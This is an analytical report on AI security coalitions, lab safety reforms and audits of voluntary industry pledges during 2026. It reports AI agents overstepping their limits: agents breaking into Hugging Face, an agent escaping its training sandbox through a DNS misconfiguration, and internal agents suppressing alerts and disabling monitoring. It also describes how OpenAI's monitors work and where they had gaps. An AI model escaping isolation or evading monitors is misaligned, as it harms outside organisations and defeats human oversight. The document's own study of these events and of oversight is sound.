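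SAFE, the draft reporting scheme, is the only item on either list that several members wrote together. Some tools combine the work of two members. Cisco's DefenseClaw, for example, runs on OpenShell, an Nvidia program that limits what an agent can see and do. But Nvidia offers OpenShell openly, so Cisco could have built on it without joining a coalition.

Other entries are contributions only in a loose sense. Nvidia lists CrowdStrike's work adapting an Nvidia model to write search queries for LogScale, CrowdStrike's own commercial product. Akamai's entry consists of its research and its regular reports on internet threats.

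The only usage figures on the August list come from Uber. Its ADR system reconstructs what an agent did, from the first prompt to the outcome, and handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices, apparently Uber's own. The figures are good evidence that the software works at scale, but not that any other company has adopted it.

Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Infosecurity Magazine that SAFE was the Alliance's first accomplishment. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, said in the same article that he was still waiting for Nvidia and the head of the Linux Foundation to work out the Alliance's end goal.

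### How NOOA works

NOOA is the most substantial new tool that Nvidia released for the launch. Its name stands for NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agents. A developer writes an agent as a Python class, which is a standard way for programmers to bundle data with the functions that use it. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) explains how the parts of a class correspond to the parts of an agent:

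- The methods, or functions, define what the agent can do.
- The fields hold its current state, such as what it has found so far.
- The descriptions that programmers attach to their code serve as the agent's prompts.
- The type annotations, which specify what kind of data goes in and comes out, act as contracts.

Suppose a security team builds an agent to investigate logs, with one method that searches a log and another that looks up an internet address. If a colleague later adds a method that deletes files, a reviewer can see the change in a few lines of code and reject it. The team can also rerun its tests after every change and return to an earlier version if one fails. Programmers have done this with ordinary software for decades, but it is harder when an agent's instructions and permissions are spread across many prompts and settings.

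Nvidia warns that NOOA is not a containment boundary. An agent that can run commands through one of its methods might use them to reach files or networks the developer never considered. Preventing that requires isolating the agent, which tools like OpenShell are designed to do. OpenAI's agents escaped in July because isolation failed, so a framework like NOOA might have made their actions easier to trace but would not have contained them.

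NOOA is also still a research preview. A cautious company would try it on low-risk work first, so wide adoption within a few months would be surprising.

### Akrites' shared response team

Akrites exists because many people now scan the same code with similar AI tools and send the same findings to the same few volunteers. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May that duplicate reports had made the project's private security mailing list almost unmanageable. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it was receiving about 70 messages a month in its security inbox, up from about nine.

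Akrites' response team is supposed to sort these reports before maintainers see them. A member or an AI tool submits each report, which must include a proposed patch. The team ranks the report using priorities set by members, then checks the patch and the demonstration attack. An AI model helps find duplicates. The team's engineers then send the patch to the maintainers for review and keep the flaw secret for as long as the project's policy requires. Akrites publishes the details once that period ends and the maintainers have accepted the patch.

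Requiring a patch is sensible because it moves work from the volunteers to the companies that find the flaws. In Robinson's words, "Just finding the problem is not useful". Letting members set the priorities is more questionable. Software that banks and cloud companies use will probably come first, while a program that matters mainly to hospitals may wait, since no hospital is a founding member.

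The only counts available are Robinson's. Two months after the launch, he had received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. Neither he nor Akrites appears to have published how many patches resulted from them.

Most of those reports arrived before Akrites had a finished system for handling them. Its platform builds on VINCE, a program Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. In mid-August, Infosecurity Magazine reported that experts from member companies were about to test the platform's security and that it should start taking automated reports in September, but no confirmation that it did has surfaced.

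Robinson says the system can take tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens to hundreds of patches a day. The platform was not yet running when he said this, so he was describing its intended capacity. Akrites could still help if it fell far short of that. For example, if 30% of reports are duplicates and the team removes them all, maintainers will have 30% fewer to read.

Two narrower efforts have published more results. OSERA, a group of banks that plans to work with Akrites, released patches for four important Java frameworks in a pilot and tested the whole process with three member banks. The result was small but got as far as adoption. Athena, which the software company Chainguard runs with its customers and partners, had processed over 40,000 flaws by early July, according to Chainguard's chief executive. This figure is much less informative than OSERA's count of four frameworks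 because "processed" could mean anything from received to repaired.

### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has the most detailed public record of the six coalitions because Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source software. The harshest assessment of the ledger is researcher Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws.

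By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger:

- 217 marked fixed;
- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed;
- 193 not yet reported;
- 1,654 duplicates; and
- 419 withdrawn.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's separate dashboard, where the company counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to its report. VulnCheck's own records also contain 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that have an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

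Garrity had noticed the mismatch two months earlier. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it carefully enough. Putting the two sets of figures side by side shows how much the choice of count matters:

| | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
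| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |

Garrity bases his claim that fixes have stalled on the increase of 15. The dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same eight weeks, so maintainers were still fixing things. But findings grew more than 50 times as fast as patches, even by the higher count, so he is right that fixes are falling behind.

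Most of the findings are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that have a patch, about 12% (629 of 5,087). Around half of the 5,087 reports entered the ledger after early September, so the share may rise as maintainers work through them.

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before publication, but it had given its own explanation a month earlier in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but its reviewers had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. The company therefore launched a free scanner that open-source projects can sign up for. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Maintainers get reports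 faster this way, but these volunteers then have to do the checking.

Early results at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are poor. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers have assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 of those 25, about three-quarters, as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic, by contrast, puts the true-positive rate of its findings at 94.2%.

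Both figures could be accurate. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if it is a duplicate or if the maintainers decide not to fix it. VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to the new scanner, so outside firms probably had not checked them. Curl is only one project, and years of scrutiny have left it with fewer easy flaws, but its results suggest that the 94.2% rate should not be applied to unchecked reports.

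Claude, the model that rates the flaws, also exaggerates their severity. According to Garrity, it rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. This wastes maintainers' time because they cannot use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

One of VulnCheck's criticisms is weak. Garrity argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But Glasswing aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so one would expect a low number whether the project was working well or the flaws had never mattered.

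The ledger also leaves out everything partners fix in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which is the closest any of the six bodies has come to showing that it prevented a loss. But Anthropic chose these examples and has an interest in making its model look useful, just as VulnCheck has an interest in selling its data.

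Glasswing will soon be harder to judge as a coalition. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic is sorting Glasswing's members and other vetted security professionals into the same three levels of access. Fixes by the original partners may be difficult to separate from those by any other approved customer.

### Guidance papers and private exchanges

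In March 2026, the resource page of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) listed six recent publications. Two of them, a list of controls for executives and a call to action, are mainly introductory. The others are more technical:

- principles for designing secure agents (July 2025);
- a paper on signing model files cryptographically, so that users can tell if somebody has altered them (September 2025);
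- a framework for responding to AI incidents (October 2025); and
- a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data (January 2026).

All six are free. CoSAI says it tracks which guidance readers use, but the page gives no adoption figures. Even download counts would show only interest, since a security team can download a framework and agree with all of it without changing its practices.

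CoSAI's principles tell developers to set trust boundaries, give agents as few privileges as possible and keep their actions auditable. OpenAI was a CoSAI sponsor, and the principles had been public for almost a year when its agents got out in the July break-in. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had applied the principles badly or thought they did not cover research tests.

The Frontier Model Forum's output is harder to see. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. These exchanges have to be confidential, because a method of getting around one company's safeguards may also work on another's. As a result, outsiders do not know how often members share information.

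In 2026, members also worked together to stop others from copying their models. A company can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If it spreads the questions across several developers' models, each developer sees only some of them, so developers may detect more copying by sharing what they find.

Members can easily cooperate against copying because outsiders do it and every member stands to lose business. No public information shows whether members also share information about failures by their own agents, or whether OpenAI told the others when one of its agents reached the internet in May.

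### Work that might have happened anyway

The biggest problem with crediting the Alliance for its members' tools is that no one can tell from a count of outputs what the companies would have done without it. Nvidia's chip business gives it a reason to release security software with or without an alliance, and it was still releasing such software in October, after handing the Alliance to the Linux Foundation. Two posts dated 21 October, listed in NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity*, describe its systems for controlling agents while they run.

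Glasswing has a stronger claim to credit for the flaws its partners found, because they could not have used Claude Mythos Preview in April without Anthropic's permission. But they might have found some of the same flaws with another company's model, since OpenAI had opened its own scheme for vetted defenders two months earlier.

The ledger contains some evidence that others were finding these flaws anyway. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,650 in November, and he thinks findings waited so long that someone else reported them first. Some duplicates may instead be flaws that Anthropic's models reported twice. Where Garrity is right, Glasswing's models found real flaws but did not affect whether they were fixed.

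Akrites also overlaps with other efforts. Lightwell and Athena repair open-source code for their customers, and in July the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to collect and patch flaws. Without Akrites, these efforts would probably have produced some of the same patches.

Akrites is nevertheless in the best position to measure its own effect. Its process ends with measuring outcomes, and its team cannot help every project at once, so it could publish how long patches take at the projects it helps and at similar ones still waiting. If the projects it helped released patches much faster and their users installed them sooner, that would be far better evidence of its effect than the total number of reports.

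## What changed at the AI labs, and what caused it

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly stopped training runs, began monitoring far more of its agents' activity and ended live internet access in frontier training. Anthropic slowed some of its work and later postponed training its next model. Neither company had joined the Alliance. Their changes matter more directly for security than most of the coalitions' output, because their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

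| Change | Company's stated reason | What came shortly before | Similar proposal from a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, July | The break-in | The break-in | General design principles from CoSAI, 2025 |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced 18 August | The break-in and a new model's hacking ability | AI employees' letter on pacing, 28 July | None has surfaced |
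| OpenAI widens its monitoring, announced 18 August | The break-in and a new model's hacking ability | SAFE draft, 4 August | SAFE draft |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its top models, 20 September to 1 October | An agent had reached the internet | The agent's escape | None has surfaced |
| OpenAI ends live internet access in frontier training, reported 23 October | The break-in | The September escape, the White House Accord and a Californian subpoena | SAFE draft |
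| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | Better security and alignment | California's suit against OpenAI | None has surfaced |

### OpenAI's first response

Right after the break-in, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

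The break-in almost certainly caused this pause, because OpenAI stopped the kind of run that had just gone wrong.

The changes OpenAI announced on 18 August are harder to trace to a single cause. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safeguards to what a model can do. Rapid progress in its research had added to the urgency.

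At least one of the August changes was a response to Astra's ability. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that the model might be at the Critical level and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI might well have done this even if its agents had never accessed Hugging Face.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on frontier reinforcement learning and on models its staff were using, and left out some other runs with tools. From August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. That is a sign that the change was real, since a company that only wanted good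 publicity could have chosen a measure that needed less computing power.

The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Research, including some by Anthropic, has shown that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

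### The September escape

On 20 September an OpenAI agent again got outside its training environment. While working on a training task that involved searching for information, it sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a configuration error in the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

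In July, OpenAI's alarm had gone off eight days after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. One agent querying a chatbot is easier to follow than hundreds attacking a company, but the improvement from eight days to 15 minutes is still some evidence that the new monitoring worked. But the isolation failed again after two months of work on it. The response was also slow by the standard OpenAI had set in August, under which staff should pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That standard covered only the most serious alerts, and it is unclear whether this was one.

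OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company also paused their use with tools. OpenAI investigated the gap and added blocks at two independent layers. The cause is clear here too, because the pause began on the day of the escape.

By 23 October, OpenAI had decided to end internet access for frontier models during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the decision to a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new rules. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now automatically pauses a run if a model reaches the internet, and can stop a research model's output within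 35 seconds of being ordered to. Models must pass a safety review before employees use them for ordinary work, and another before public release. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its standards.

OpenAI has made less progress on safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that aviation and nuclear power use to show a system is safe enough to operate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were still a goal at that point.

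METR, an outside group, also tested the monitoring and reported several gaps in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### Anthropic's slower pace

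Anthropic also had incidents to respond to that summer, some from its own tests and some from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the institute counted 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

By early September, Anthropic had announced temporary changes to its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

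The larger change came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

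If this statement is accurate, no sudden emergency caused the delay. The summer's incidents may still have convinced Anthropic's leaders that their safeguards needed more time, even though none of those incidents determined the date. Companies also generally prefer to present a delay as the result of foresight.

Anthropic's employees are another possible influence. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. Anthropic wrote, according to Fortune, that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and that it would soon explain how it meant to contribute. The November delay is consistent with that promise. The signatories were individuals, so the letter is not a coalition of companies in the sense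 used here.

### Investigators and the California suit

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research put more pressure on OpenAI to explain itself than to change its training. The published findings cannot have caused the August changes, because Wijk and colleagues released their report on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its wider monitoring. But OpenAI may have learned something from the investigators before publication, or acted partly because it knew a report was coming.

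California had legal powers that METR lacked. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab has identified.

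The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most a third of them, which matters for any voluntary reporting scheme. OpenAI might define an incident differently. The company now lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, but its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

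The financial penalties may be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and is seeking court orders that would force the company to change them, whereas no coalition can impose anything comparable.

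OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* two days after Bonta sued, and may have chosen the date with the suit in mind. But the suit came too late to have prompted the most important measures. OpenAI had widened its monitoring in August, paused training in September and announced the end of internet access in October. The investigation could have influenced the October decision, since OpenAI had received the subpoena by then.

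### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

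The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, and agreed dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies also set January dates for board reviews.

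Like the coalitions, the Accord binds only companies that agreed to it, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that it has no penalty for missing a date. Unlike the coalitions, it is an agreement with a government, whose officials can call the companies back to a meeting and ask what they have done, as they did in December. Officials also have other ways to hurt a company that disappoints them. In June, for example, export controls stopped Anthropic from distributing two models. Members of the Alliance can do little more than complain if another member does nothing.

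The Accord also reaches companies that the Alliance does not, since four of its six signatories are absent from the Alliance's membership list.

How much pressure the Accord creates depends on what companies expect to happen if they ignore it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. That possibility would give companies a reason to comply now. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies that believed him would have less to fear, and might even value the Accord as a way to avoid a law, as the economic models of self-regulation predict.

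The Accord cannot have caused OpenAI's August changes or the start of its September pause, unless the company was already preparing for it. It could have contributed to the October decision on internet access or to Anthropic's delay, but neither company cited it as a reason. On 31 December, outsiders can test the Accord's own effect by seeing which companies have hired an auditor.

### Why the order of events proves little

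In the 12 days from 20 September to 1 October, an agent escaped, OpenAI paused its top models and proposed safety documentation, the White House signed the Accord, California served a subpoena and OpenAI's pause ended. Any change later in October came after all of these events, so the dates alone cannot show which of them mattered. People who already believe in lawsuits, coalitions or voluntary agreements could each use this timeline to support their view.

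The break-in helped bring about both the Alliance and OpenAI's reforms, so they would have appeared in the same summer even if neither had affected the other.

A lab that expects a lawsuit may also improve its safeguards before anyone files it. Dates can therefore rule out an event as the cause of an earlier change only if the company could not have anticipated the event, and they are even less useful for establishing what did cause the change.

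The content of a change is better evidence of its cause. OpenAI's changes closely match the failures that came before them. It stopped runs with code and internet access after agents used both to break into another company, and it added network blocks after an agent found a way through the network. In both cases the company named the incident as the reason. A general wish to please regulators would explain these details much less well.

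### Looking for a coalition's influence

The SAFE draft is the coalitions' best claim to influence. Its suggested measures included live monitoring, network blocks and automatic stops. OpenAI announced wider monitoring two weeks after the draft appeared and had introduced versions of the other two measures by November.

These measures do resemble the draft, but it is probably not their main cause. OpenAI had promised tighter controls in July, before the draft existed, and security engineers would have thought of most of the measures without it. CoSAI's 2025 principles on agents' privileges and trust boundaries could also have influenced OpenAI, but the company announced work on both in its research systems only after the break-in. The principles may have helped its engineers decide what to build, but the company funded the work because of the break-in.

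OpenAI's August post does not credit any coalition with the changes, though it says the company intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. EconoTimes and 日本時事新聞 do not mention a coalition in their accounts of the November document either. These omissions are only weak evidence that coalitions had no influence. A company has little reason to share credit for its reforms, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information confidentially, so a competitor's warning could have led to a change without outsiders knowing.

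OpenAI has been more open about wanting government help. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident in arguing that governments should require AI developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. Such a requirement would also impose similar costs on OpenAI's competitors.

Incentives may explain why the labs made some changes alone and want to make others together. Better isolation protects the company that adopts it from another embarrassing escape, so OpenAI had good reason to act alone. But a lab that slows its development of more capable models alone may fall behind. Axios compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. A coalition could make more difference here, but none of the six coalitions has publicly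 committed its members to slow down together.

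## Scored audits of AI companies' voluntary pledges

Nobody has yet scored the Alliance's members against their promises, and its launch statement contains almost nothing to score. But researchers have checked how well many of the same companies kept earlier joint pledges. As in a coalition, competitors agreed to the same text and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

### The 2023 pledges to the White House

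In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The White House Accord of 2026 is a separate agreement.

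Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, gathered by the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, which is only moderately good because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. They settled the rest with their co-authors.

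Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government consortium, and another for describing what their models can do, which companies do anyway to attract customers.

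### Protecting model weights

Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights is the most closely related to security, because a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. It also had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues asked three questions about it. In the table, "no" means they did not find enough public evidence.

| Company | Keeps weights in a secure environment | Has a programme to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it | Score |
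|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| Ten others | No | No | No | 0% |

To get the point for limiting access, a company had to show that its restrictions applied specifically to model weights, not just to data or code. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not, because it had described tools for managing access without specifically saying that they covered weights. Yet Anthropic had also written that it was introducing two-person controls to protect its weights. It seems unlikely that any employee could simply copy the weights, so Anthropic may have lost the point because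 of how it worded a document.

Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, which it got by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models. The average is very low whether Palantir is counted as zero (17%) or left out (18%).

Some of the zero scores are harsh, because the commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, but the researchers judged Meta and Stability AI on models whose weights the companies had already published. Both companies still had unreleased models to protect, though they had less to lose from a theft. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting pledges to each company's role. That would matter for the Alliance too, since many of its members release open-weight models.

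### Silence and secrecy

Companies have a good objection to scores like these: a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help anyone planning to steal them, so the most careful company might publish the least. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but reply that at least one company met each of the three requirements in public, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. This is persuasive for basic facts. A thief learns little from hearing that an insider-threat programme exists, though that statement is also poor evidence that the programme works.

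Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full and still lose most of the points for them if it published nothing about them. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, while only two of the 16 got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Some of this gap must come from differences in what outsiders can see, so it is weak evidence that companies neglect the commitments that don't require publication.

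Companies' failure to report lowered scores even more in an audit of an election accord. In February 2024, 27 technology companies made eight pledges at the Munich Security Conference to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the companies' statements to a US senator, the accord's website and the center itself for *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It rated each pledge as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided". About two-thirds of the failing marks were for reports that companies never submitted, according to the center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

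Google's pledge to educate the public got two different ratings. On the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the reviewers rated the pledge partly met. In its letter to the senator, Google listed specific programmes, including a €25 million investment, and the reviewers rated the pledge met. Google's conduct was presumably much the same in both cases, but the letter described it in more detail. The reviewers used the better rating in their overall results.

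Companies have less excuse for silence here than on weight security, because transparency was one of the eight pledges, but only 12 companies answered the Brennan Center's own request. The center's ratings could also be too generous, since the reviewers accepted every claim without checking it.

### Specific and vague pledges

Vague pledges are easier to get credit for. In 2023 the companies promised to protect children but did not say how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this pledge because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

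A specific pledge gives an auditor grounds to refuse a company a point. One option in the 2023 commitments was to include AI systems in existing bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as evidence of compliance but got no point, because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

The Brennan Center's reviewers also scored companies more strictly where the election accord used binding language than where it only suggested actions, so a coalition could raise its members' scores by writing weaker promises.

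Companies keep some specific pledges. The highest average score in the White House audit, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images as such. Half the companies made no such content and got full marks automatically, but the other eight averaged 84%. Six of those eight helped lead the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body with a technical standard for labelling content, and all six got full marks. Stability AI and Apple, which were not affiliated with the coalition, got 75% and 0%.

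This is the most encouraging result in these audits for coalitions that write concrete standards, but it is weak evidence that the coalition caused the labelling. Companies that already planned to label their content had the most reason to join, and Wang and colleagues gave some of them a point for membership itself.

### Publishing a policy and following it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. These are policies for identifying catastrophic risks and deciding when to add safeguards or stop. Four more companies joined later.

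Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral and Z.ai, both signatories, had not. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test when the deadline passed in February 2025. It judged that ten of the original 16 signatories had publicly fallen short on at least one part of the commitment, and gave no company a grade above B-.

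A published framework may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the framework provides for an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic got 75% for describing such a role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25% for mentioning a similar role without details. The median score on this criterion was 0%.

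Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding because the researchers took it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise much more without devising new provisions. G42's third-place result warrants caution because the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the company's framework.

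None of these points depends on what a company does. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues mention this as a warning that their method could overrate a company that writes detailed promises and breaks them.

A California law gives companies more reason to follow their frameworks, because a large developer that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguely, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

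Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that had scored 34%. By that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. An auditor who checks conduct only against the current policy would miss these changes.

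*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under such commitments as "failing", partly because the labs define safety, judge their own compliance and revise the commitments alone. A coalition may have an advantage here, because a single member cannot rewrite shared rules, although it can leave.

### OpenAI's grades before the break-in

The *AI Safety Index* covers more than pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 topics and gave nine companies a letter grade in each of six areas. The institute then averaged the experts' grades.

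The experts decide for themselves how much each topic counts. One of the ten topics under information sharing is whether a company kept its Seoul commitments. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework, got a D- for information sharing and an F for safety frameworks. Outsiders cannot tell how much the broken promise lowered either grade, because the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential.

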